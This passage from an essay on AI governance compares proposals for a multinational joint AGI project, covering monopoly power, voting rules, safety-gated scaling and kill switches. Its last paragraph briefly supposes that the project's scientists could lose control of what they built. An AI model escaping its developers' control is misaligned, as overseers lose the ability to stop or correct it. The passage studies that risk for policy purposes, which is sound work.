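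A second objection is that one project with a monopoly would concentrate power. Forethought accepts this risk and lists others, including slow decisions and less innovation than private companies would produce. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would probably bring AGI sooner. MacAskill thinks these risks are worth taking because a developer far ahead of its rivals could pause at dangerous moments, and because a group of democracies is less likely than a single government to become a dictatorship. The voting rules weaken the argument about dictatorship, since the United States could pass most decisions alone.

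Hausenloy and colleagues answer the safety objection differently. Their consortium would first build models no more capable than existing ones and would expand them only after proving them safe. If nobody found a proof, the consortium would stop building, so the plan is close to a halt in development. Finke suggests making a joint project a condition for relaxing existing limits on AI, but warns that any state whose participation was required could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

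Much of the disagreement depends on whether the main danger is the race between developers or the technology itself. A joint project could reduce the pressure to hurry, but shared ownership would not help if the project's scientists could not control what they built. A member that came to believe they could not would gain little by leaving, because the danger would reach it anyway. It would need to be able to stop the work, and of these designs only the kill switches might let a single government do that.
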